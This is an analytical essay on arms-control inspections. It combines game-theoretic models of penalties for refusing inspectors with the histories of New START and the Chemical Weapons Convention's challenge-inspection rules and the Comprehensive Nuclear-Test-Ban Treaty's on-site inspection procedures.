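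Monitoring has to be good enough to make secret arming a bad bet. Let λ be the chance that one round of effort produces the weapon, τ the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of the effort. Let S be the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, and T the advantage it would get from the weapon. Leaving aside the discount on future rounds, the state complies if:

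[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λT − k

If λ = 0.1, S = 10, T = 60 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 5 and τ must be at least 0.44, so the watcher needs to catch about 44 per cent of unsuccessful efforts in each round. A faster or more decisive weapon raises that figure.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and they call the maximum that inspectors can be allowed to see the security requirement. If inspectors see too much, the watching state may gain more from attacking, or from building the right countermeasures, than from keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though one would save both sides money. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

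Their model also includes a form of refusal, in which the state closes itself to monitoring and then arms. The watcher sees this and can respond immediately, whereas it might miss secret arming for several rounds. But closing also prevents the watcher from attacking while the state's defences are exposed. A state that expects an attack therefore has a reason to close itself to monitoring whether or not it wants the forbidden weapon.

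Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq, the period between the world wars, and the Cold War. The interwar naval treaties limited large warships and had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary espionage was enough to check compliance. Aircraft were harder to control because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections for land and air forces, Britain refused them, and the powers reached no agreement. The United States worried, among other things, about what Japanese inspectors might discover about the defences of the Philippines. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept the same visits at home. In 1987, the two governments agreed on narrower inspections that protected more secrets.

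The British case is persuasive because ministers and admirals admitted the weakness to one another in private papers, where they had little reason to invent it. The Soviet evidence is thinner because, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, records of internal discussions are harder to obtain. The missile agreement also followed a change of Soviet leader, so a milder trade-off may not fully explain it. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

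A government with real secrets and a government with illegal weapons will give the same explanation for refusing, and a single government may have both. The theory provides no way to distinguish the two motives, but it suggests where honest refusals are likely. An army base or a security headquarters holds many secrets unrelated to illegal weapons, while a civilian reactor usually holds few. A board deciding whether to draw an adverse inference should therefore give more weight to a refusal at a reactor than to one at a base or headquarters.

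### What the penalty has to outweigh

Treating refusal as an offence raises a different problem, which a small model makes clearer. Let G be the gain from violating the agreement, p the chance that an inspection detects the violation, and V the penalty if it does. Let R be the penalty for refusing inspection, and C the harm to an honest state from admitting inspectors, mainly through exposed secrets.

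A violator facing an inspection can refuse and incur the penalty R, or admit the inspectors and face an expected penalty of pV. It will choose whichever is smaller, so both R and pV must be larger than G to deter the violation. An honest state compares C with R and admits the inspectors only if C is smaller.

In this example, G = 5, p = 0.6 and V = 12, so pV = 7.2. The table compares refusal penalties of 3 and 8.

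| State | If refusing costs 3 | If refusing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Violator | Refuses and loses 3; cheating still pays by 2 | Would admit inspectors and lose 7.2 on average; cheating does not pay |
| Honest state with C = 4 | Refuses and loses 3 | Admits inspectors at a cost of 4 |
| Honest state with C = 9 | Refuses and loses 3 | Refuses and loses 8 |

With R at 3, raising the penalty for a proven violation (V) from 12 to 1,200 makes no difference, because the violator would still refuse inspection and incur a penalty of 3. Negotiators who write severe punishments for cheating but none for blocking inspectors have in effect set R close to zero.

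Raising R to 8 deters the violator and persuades the first honest state to admit inspectors. The second honest state still refuses, and it loses an extra 5. It would admit inspectors only if the penalty were above 9, and it would then lose 9 by admitting them.

The alternative is to lower C. If managed access reduced the second state's cost from 9 to 6, it would accept inspection rather than face the penalty of 8. But limiting what inspectors see may also lower p, the chance that they detect cheating. If p fell below about 0.42 in this example, pV would be less than the gain of 5 and cheating would be worthwhile again. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies to the design of penalties too.

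The model assumes that every violation leads to a request for inspection. If only one in four does, the expected loss falls from 7.2 to 1.8, and the penalties would have to be much larger. The model also treats refusal as a single act, although stalling can lower p and may avoid R altogether. It leaves out mistakes by inspectors, requests made to harass a rival, and states that decline to join because they expect the burden of inspections to outweigh the agreement's benefits.

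It also leaves out the violator's innocent secrets. If those are worth 4, the violator loses 11.2 on average by admitting inspectors, so it would rather refuse and take the penalty of 8. It is still deterred from cheating, since 8 is more than 5. A government that cheated anyway would refuse inspection, while an honest state with the same secrets would admit inspectors. A well-chosen penalty can therefore make refusal better evidence of guilt by giving honest states a reason not to refuse.

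### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied a related problem since the early 1960s. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed how an inspector with a limited number of visits should use them when the other side can choose when to cheat. Suppose that a test ban allows one inspection and two suspicious tremors will occur. The cheat will wait for the second tremor if the inspector always visits the first, and will test at once if the inspector always waits.

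The inspector therefore has to choose at random. Suppose an undetected test is worth 1 to the cheat, a detected test −1, and compliance 0. The inspector's best plan is to visit the first tremor with probability one-third and otherwise save the visit for the second. The cheat then gains one-third on average whichever moment it picks, and any other plan would let it gain more.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing such a random plan in advance, if the other side believes it. A potential cheat that would rather comply than be caught can then see that complying is its best choice. Rudolf Avenhaus later applied inspection games to nuclear accounting, in which imprecise measurements can make honest records look suspicious. The inspector must decide how large a discrepancy to act on, weighing the risk of accusing innocent operators against the risk of missing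 a theft.

These games help work out p, the chance of detection, but in the classic versions the inspected side decides when to cheat and cannot bar the inspector. Coe and Vaynman similarly criticize later work by Donald Wittman and Marc Kilgour, which looked for the best verification design but ignored the danger that verification might pose to the inspected state. Once a player can refuse inspection, better inspection plans deter cheating only up to the level of R.

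### After detection

Both penalties in the model depend on someone imposing them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued that the risk of detection would deter a state only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gain. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. At the time, American debate concentrated on whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé thought a violator might expect to be caught and still go ahead, because it could discourage the response or live with it.

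*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the responses Iklé considered. Iklé expected world opinion to forget quickly. He also expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain, because the injured country might have other policies it did not want to endanger. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which return the balance of forces to what it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further.

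Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. Iklé described the cheat's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the model, restoration only takes back the gain of 5, so V is 5. With a detection chance of 0.6, the violator expects to lose 3 and gain 5. A punitive V of 12 does deter, but the injured country then has to pay for new weapons and risk a faster arms race, so a potential violator may doubt that the country will impose the penalty.

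The same doubt weakens a penalty for refusal. If R is 8 but the other governments have an even chance of agreeing to impose it, the violator expects to lose 4 and still gains by cheating. This is a reason to prefer penalties that take effect without a new vote, and it explains why governments are reluctant to accept them.

Later cases give Iklé some support. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined violations by Weimar Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. Moscow built it anyway because it expected a response it could bear. In three of the four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the other governments cared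 about stopping it.

According to Koch and colleagues, fear of detection and response had some effect on Germany and Iraq. They concede that their sample is skewed because every case in it involved a violation, so it cannot show how often a threat prevented one. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research institute sceptical of arms control, has since repeated the charge that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

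Agreements with many parties are also weak because, as Roberts points out, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. He notes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance. Many allies also distrusted American evidence, especially after Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts suspects that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. A procedural trigger would make the evidence harder to dispute, because inspectors at a locked gate can report what happened without revealing secret intelligence, but it would not give distant governments a stronger reason to bear the cost of sanctions.

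### The case for a penalty and the burden of proof

A penalty that deters may still be unjust. Defenders of penalties for refusing inspection start from the duty to cooperate. A state that joins an inspection agreement promises to give up weapons and to admit inspectors, and other states disarm in reliance on both promises. When it bars the inspectors, the others can no longer tell whether they are safe. This harms them even if the state is hiding nothing, so the refusal is a wrong in itself.

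Critics reply that such a rule punishes the innocent and reverses the burden of proof. Normally an accuser has to prove the charge and the accused can stay silent, but under this rule the accuser only has to voice a suspicion, and the accused must then open its premises or accept the penalty. The honest state with secrets worth 9 is in this position.

The complaint about proof is correct if a board treats the refusal as proof of the weapons violation. In the first Bayesian example, such a board would be wrong about 69 per cent of the time. But a procedural trigger does not require the board to infer a weapons violation, and the accuser still has to prove the refusal. The inspected state loses only the ability to avoid all consequences by withholding evidence.

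The International Court of Justice was similarly careful in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships. It held that Albania's control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof, but allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. When Britain withheld some naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from that refusal beyond what the events themselves showed.

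A refusal can also carry a smaller penalty than proven cheating. In the worked example, the penalty for refusal, R, has to exceed 5, while the penalty for a proven violation is 12. A board could therefore impose 8 for a refusal and keep 12 for a state it has shown to be cheating. The International Group on Global Security takes the compatible view that no violation should be ignored, but that violations do not all deserve the same treatment.

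Defenders also argue that the inspected state consented to the rule when it joined. This argument is strong for a treaty that states negotiated freely, but weak for terms that victors imposed, as the Allies did on Germany in 1919. Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, so the states most likely to face the penalty may also have the best reason to call it unfair.

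None of these replies removes the loss to the honest state that values its secrets at 9. Better inspection methods can make such states rarer. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, although the inspected state would have to trust that its rivals had not infiltrated the team. The form of the penalty also matters, because the government chooses to refuse but its population bears much of the harm from a trade embargo. Suspending the government's vote in the treaty body, or its access to sensitive technology, would put more of the burden on those who made the decision.

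If a penalty ended as soon as inspectors entered, a guilty state could still delay them long enough to clear the site. One remedy is to lift most of the penalty on entry and keep the rest until the state has accounted for what happened at the site during the delay, for example with records, camera footage and staff interviews.

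## Inspections between two nuclear powers: from the test-ban talks to New START

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, while the United States asked for seven.

Each inspection would have been a visit to the site of a suspicious tremor. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so some tremors would remain unexplained every year. The quota set how many of these foreign inspectors could investigate. If 50 tremors remained unexplained, one of them was a bomb test, and the inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would give them a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and seven visits a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors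 would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota came close to guaranteeing that they would find the test.

According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. Each extra visit reduced that doubt but also gave the visitors another chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and they never settled their differences. The treaty that they and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

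Intrusive inspections began only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases, stores and test sites, and kept a permanent watch outside one assembly plant. START, signed in 1991, cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half, and New START replaced it in 2011.

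### From notice to report

START allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year and New START allowed 18, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Ten of the 18 were "Type One" inspections at bases for deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The other eight covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

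The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the cut from 28 inspections was smaller than it looked. One Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START, and there were only 35 sites to visit in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START. Inspections per site roughly doubled if each Type One inspection is counted as two, but rose by nearer 30 per cent if it is counted as one.

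Much of the preparation was meant to make refusal difficult. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary on the START rules, explains that each side drew up a list of up to 400 inspectors. The other side could reject an inspector only for a specific reason, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion, and had to issue visas to everyone it accepted. Under rules like these, a government could not quietly keep out an expert by delaying a visa, as Syria later did to the chemical weapons inspectors.

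Under New START, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice of when its team would land, without naming the site to be inspected. The host had to approve the flight plan at least three hours before the aircraft left its last foreign airfield, so a host that stalled would miss a written deadline. Normally within four hours of landing, the team leader told the escorts which site the team would visit and what type of inspection it would carry out. The host then had to keep in place the missiles, launchers or bombers that the team had come to check.

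At the base, the inspectors completed the preliminary procedures, named the missile they wanted to see and counted the warheads on it. If a quarter of Russia's deployed missiles had carried an extra warhead, one inspection of a randomly chosen missile would have had a 75 per cent chance of missing the cheating, but ten in a year would have had only about a 6 per cent chance. If only one missile in twenty had carried an extra warhead, the ten inspections would more likely than not have found nothing. The method suited the standard that Podvig and Woolf attribute to these treaties, which was to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond.

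At the end of an inspection, the team wrote a report. Either government could take an unresolved question to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

Neither treaty let inspectors search wherever they liked. START allowed "suspect-site" inspections to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, but only at plants on an agreed list, and each inspection counted against the ordinary quota.

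### The red box

START prohibited either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. Any new type had to look different enough for inspectors to tell it from the old one. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile with several warheads that it declared to be a new type. According to Podvig and Woolf, it was essentially identical to the single-warhead Topol-M, so inspectors looking at a closed container could not have told which missile was inside.

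Podvig and Woolf think that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a serious one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States apparently decided not to pursue the matter. Russia kept the extra warheads, and the START commission agreed that Russia would paint the RS-24's launcher distinctively and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

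The commission could work out this solution because neither government wanted a quarrel. Russia had not barred any inspectors, so the episode is little evidence of what a commission can do when a government has decided to bar them.

### Without an outside judge

Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Russian negotiators never set up an organisation to collect evidence, settle disputes or enforce their treaties. Only the two governments sat on the commissions, and either could veto action by the UN Security Council. If one government turned inspectors away, the other could therefore protest, withhold some of its own cooperation, or leave the treaty.

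A country that suspected a violation could refuse to sign the next treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave the United States no right to inspect the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but in 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress visit. They concluded that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, though they largely agreed that it would be of little use for missile defence. American officials then told Moscow that the Senate would be reluctant to approve the planned START treaty while the dispute continued. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted START, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar.

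That kind of pressure is possible only when the violator wants a future agreement. The dispute over the INF Treaty ended instead in American withdrawal. Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence, but it shared that evidence only with some allies. The treaty's commission did not formally meet to discuss the dispute until late 2016. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

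Answering a refusal in kind imposes only a limited penalty. If Russia closes a base to American inspectors and Washington closes one of its own in response, Russia loses only what its inspectors would have learned there. In the earlier model, the penalty for refusing, R, is then whatever the refusing state thinks its own inspections are worth. A government that expects little from them, or says that it cannot carry them out anyway, loses little by refusing.

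### Russia closes its bases

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Inspectors carried out 328 inspections under the treaty. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of the pandemic, and neither side carried out another.

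*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site. Within a day, Russia had "temporarily exempted" all its facilities from inspection.

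Moscow said American restrictions on flights and visas prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. It cited a clause that lets a party exempt a facility temporarily, and insisted that it remained fully committed to the treaty. The State Department replied that the clause was meant for particular conditions at particular facilities, that Russia had named none, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling.

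MacDonald (2022), in *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, called the Russian explanation "disingenuous" because the United States could exempt treaty inspectors from its restrictions. She noted that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had himself said that an American request to inspect within days triggered the suspension. She suspected that Russia did not want Americans inside its bases while the United States was helping Ukraine fight it. If so, Russia may have had a real security reason for refusing, regardless of how many warheads its missiles carried.

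The Bilateral Consultative Commission could have taken up the dispute, but it had not met since October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. The two sides arranged a session in Cairo for late November 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia called it off shortly beforehand and refused to set a new date, although the treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date.

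### What Washington found, and what it did not

Members of Congress wanted to know about the warheads as well as the inspections. In January, McCaul (2023), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the administration whether the missing inspections, or anything else, had put Russia in breach of the treaty. He asked separately whether Russia had exceeded any of the treaty's limits since 2020.

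In its report at the end of that month, the State Department found Russia non-compliant for failing to allow inspections and for failing to convene the commission in time. Neither finding was that Russia had too many weapons. The department said only that the number of warheads had become harder to verify without inspections, according to TASS's *Washington believes Russia violated New START Treaty by denying US inspections* (2023).

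It still mattered that Washington could not confirm Russia's warhead count, because in September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the New START limit. Only inspectors could check that figure, since satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone. Washington did not claim that the figure was false, because it could not show that.

The US accusations that Russia was violating New START were far easier to defend than the INF accusation. The INF accusation rested on secret intelligence, whereas Russia had itself announced that its bases were closed to New START inspectors. The two governments still disagreed about whether the treaty permitted the closure.

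On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. The Russian foreign ministry added that American hostility was a fundamental change of circumstances, and it accused the United States of breaching the treaty's numerical limits. It promised to keep to those limits and to continue announcing missile launches.

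### Withholding data in return

The United States maintained that Russia's suspension of New START was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data on American nuclear forces, and in June it stopped sending day-to-day notifications. Russia had already stopped providing both. American officials described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures that did not require suspending the treaty. In effect the steps were a procedural trigger, although the treaty contained none and the United States both made the accusation and ruled on it.

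The countermeasures were mild, and they failed to get Russia to readmit the inspectors. In May 2023, between the two steps, the United States voluntarily published the totals for its own forces that it had been withholding, in the interest of transparency. Russia had already given up its own inspections in the United States, and nothing in the withheld data could change its mind about the war. A much harsher response, such as deploying more warheads than the treaty allowed, would have released Russia from the limits it still promised to respect.

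The best argument for the mild response may be that both governments said they continued to observe those limits after 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes. The countermeasures were probably not the reason, since Russia had made its promise before Washington imposed any, but they did not lead Russia to withdraw it. With every step, however, each side knew less about the other's forces and had to rely more on the other's word.

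Reciprocity worked well for the nine years when both governments wanted to inspect each other's bases. Teams had good reason to follow the rules because they expected to inspect one month and host inspectors the next. Once Russia valued secrecy more than access, the threat of losing that access gave it little reason to allow inspections.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one five-year extension it allowed. Putin had offered in 2025 to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new agreement that included China. China refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller.

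For a few days there were signs that something might follow New START. American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that negotiators also saw a need to start new arms control talks quickly. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, though the two sides seemed far apart on what should follow.

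Six months later there were no talks, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. No treaty between the United States and Russia now requires either to let the other count its long-range warheads.

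## Inspection on demand: the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit only sites the other side had listed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any of its 193 parties demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, listed or not, and the other party has no right to refuse. Gade (2013), in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, calls this the convention's most significant feature. He spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector for the OPCW, the body that runs the convention. As of late 2026, no government appears to have demanded such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

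### From any time and place to managed access

In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft of the convention in Geneva. Its "open invitation" clause would have required each party to admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice to suspect sites belonging to its government or armed forces. The Soviet Union saw this as a licence to spy. It also objected that the clause was unequal, because the Soviet state owned its chemical plants while most American plants were private. The United States later widened the clause to answer this complaint.

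The Soviet Union first accepted inspection on demand in a different negotiation, on military exercises in Europe. In September 1986, 35 states from both Cold War blocs and the neutral countries adopted the Stockholm Document. If a state doubted that another was following the rules on announcing large exercises, it could ask to inspect the area, and the other had to agree within 24 hours. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours.

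The Stockholm document was a political commitment rather than a treaty. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and inspectors could not enter military installations or other restricted places. But the document did establish that a government could not simply refuse an inspection, and in August 1987 American officers used it to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the chemical weapons negotiators that his government would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American officials now had to consider that foreign inspectors might enter their most secret buildings, most of which had nothing to do with chemicals. In 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed weaker rules that gave the inspected state more time and more control over what inspectors saw.

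Britain had meanwhile run practice inspections at its own military sites to test whether covering equipment and negotiating access room by room could protect secrets. Negotiators included this approach, known as managed access, in the final text, which they completed in 1992.

### A challenge inspection hour by hour

A government that suspects a violation can ask the other party for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or go straight to requesting a challenge inspection. Article IX of the convention, reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires it to send the request to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW. The request must describe the suspected violation and the information behind it. The government can withhold the exact location until the Director-General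 is about to warn the inspected state.

An annex to the convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the time limits. In a hypothetical case, a government files a complete request about an undeclared site at 7 a.m. on a Monday, and the OPCW then moves as fast as the rules permit and the inspected state as slowly.

By 8 a.m. the Director-General has acknowledged the request and passed it to the inspected state, which must get at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives. The Council has until 7 p.m. to stop the inspection, and preparations continue while it deliberates. It can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

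No inspector may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the inspected state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Within 24 hours of their arrival, it must either accept the boundary that the requesting state has drawn around the site or propose another. The proposed boundary must contain the whole of the original area, so it can keep the inspectors further back but cannot leave out a building.

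The state must bring the team to the edge of the site by 8 a.m. on Wednesday, even if the two sides still disagree about the boundary. The inspectors take over monitoring the exits. They can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site.

The inspectors and the state can negotiate the boundary for another 72 hours. If they haven't agreed by then, the state's proposed boundary applies. By 8 a.m. on Saturday, 108 hours after the landing, the state must let the inspectors into the area named in the request. They then have 84 hours to inspect, until 8 p.m. the following Tuesday, unless the state agrees to more.

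On this timetable, a state that wants to hide something has five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves. Even after that, inspectors can check departing lorries but not people on foot or in private cars. Five days is enough time to remove documents or a small quantity of nerve agent, but it would be much harder to remove a production line or clean every trace of the agent from walls and drains.

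The rules are stricter for sites that the state has already declared. The state must bring the inspection team to the site's boundary within 24 hours of the team's landing, and at most types of declared plant it must let the team in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

The government that asked for the inspection may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the US agency that prepares American companies for such visits, the observer can advise the inspectors but does not have to follow the convention's confidentiality rules. The inspected state therefore decides how much of the site the observer sees.

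The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. It must then show the inspected state a draft of the final report within 20 days of finishing the inspection and complete it within 30. The report must include what the inspectors found and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they received, so any obstruction is recorded.

### What the inspected state may hide

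Under managed access, the state may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for the chemicals listed in the convention and their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn what else a company makes. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into parts of the site.

The state may also open only some of its buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which. If inspectors may open five of a base's 20 bunkers, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding chemical shells when one bunker holds them, and about a 98 per cent chance when ten do. Random selection therefore protects a base's secrets fairly well and is likely to reveal a large stockpile, but it will probably miss a single hidden batch.

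For anything it covers or closes off, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The convention requires only the effort, so a government that tries sincerely and fails has not broken this duty. The convention also forbids a state to use these protections to conceal a violation. The Council would have to decide from the inspectors' report whether the state had managed the inspectors' access, as the convention allows, or refused it.

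A state may also take account of its constitutional rules on private property and searches. In the United States, the owner of a site can withhold consent, as the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security recognise, and the government then needs a search warrant. A 1998 American law also lets the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no party that power.

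### A vote to stop and a vote to start

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, similarly obliges its members to admit inspectors but makes inspections much harder to launch. Its negotiators argued for a long time over how inspections should be approved, according to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of an official American commentary. Some governments wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the Council must vote to approve an inspection before it can start, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority.

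The test-ban treaty's negotiators chose the "green light" procedure, under which an inspection needs the Council's approval to go ahead. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for it within 96 hours of the request, according to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The agreed threshold is halfway between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34).

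| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| What the Council votes on | Whether to stop the inspection | Whether to start it |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop | 30 to start |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Fewest members who can prevent the inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Fewest members who can make sure it goes ahead | 11 | 30 |

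A state that wants to avoid a chemical weapons inspection must therefore persuade 31 governments to vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, it needs only 22 governments to withhold a vote in favour. Neither government in the dispute can vote, so if both have seats, nine of the other 39 members are enough to keep a chemical weapons inspection going, and 20 of the other 49 are enough to block a test-ban inspection.

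The two rules also treat abstentions in opposite ways. If 25 members of the test-ban Council support an inspection, 10 oppose it and 16 abstain, the inspection fails. With a similar split in the chemical weapons Council, about 8 of its 41 members would vote to stop the inspection, and it would go ahead. Governments that do not want to offend either side tend to abstain, which makes an inspection more likely under the chemical convention and less likely under the test ban.

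The larger scale of test-ban inspections may partly justify the higher hurdle for approving them. A chemical inspection lasts three and a half days at one site. A test-ban inspection can cover 1,000 square kilometres, with up to 40 inspectors for as long as 130 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*. A request for a test-ban inspection must also rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on a government's own lawfully gathered technical evidence, so the Council has evidence to assess before it votes.

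Speed also matters because some traces of an underground explosion soon fade. The negotiators rejected a proposal to make the Council wait for a full consultation with the suspected state. Instead, the state has 72 hours to explain itself while the Council deliberates. If the state stays silent, the Council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer could have averted, so the state has at least a small incentive to respond.

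Test-ban inspectors report to the Council within 25 days and then continue unless 26 members vote to stop them. Drilling for radioactive samples or staying beyond 60 days requires 26 votes in favour.

### Penalties for abusive requests

Both treaties forbid unfounded inspection requests, and each allows its Council to respond to such requests. These rules are meant to discourage governments from demanding inspections just to provoke a refusal.

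Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews every challenge inspection afterwards and considers, among other things, whether the requesting government abused its right. If so, it considers whether that government should bear some of the cost. The convention specifies no other penalty for abuse.

The test-ban treaty is tougher on frivolous or abusive requests. If the Council rejects or ends an inspection on those grounds, it can make the requesting government pay for the preparations and suspend that government's rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council, all without the approval of the full Conference of parties. A request that merely falls short of 30 votes brings no penalty.

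Heavier penalties for false alarms would arguably make more sense in the chemical convention than in the test-ban treaty. One government's request is enough to start an inspection under the chemical convention, so there is more need to deter false alarms. A test-ban request already needs the approval of 30 governments, and the threat of further penalties might discourage an honest government with imperfect evidence from making one.

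### If the state refuses anyway

If guards at the suspect site turn the inspectors away, the state has broken Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires it to permit the inspection, and the Council can find it non-compliant. Article XII sets out the next steps and is reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*.

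The Council can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses it, the Council can recommend that the Conference restrict or suspend the state's rights under the convention until it takes the necessary action. Neither step requires proof that the state has chemical weapons, so a procedural breach can be enough to trigger Article XII.

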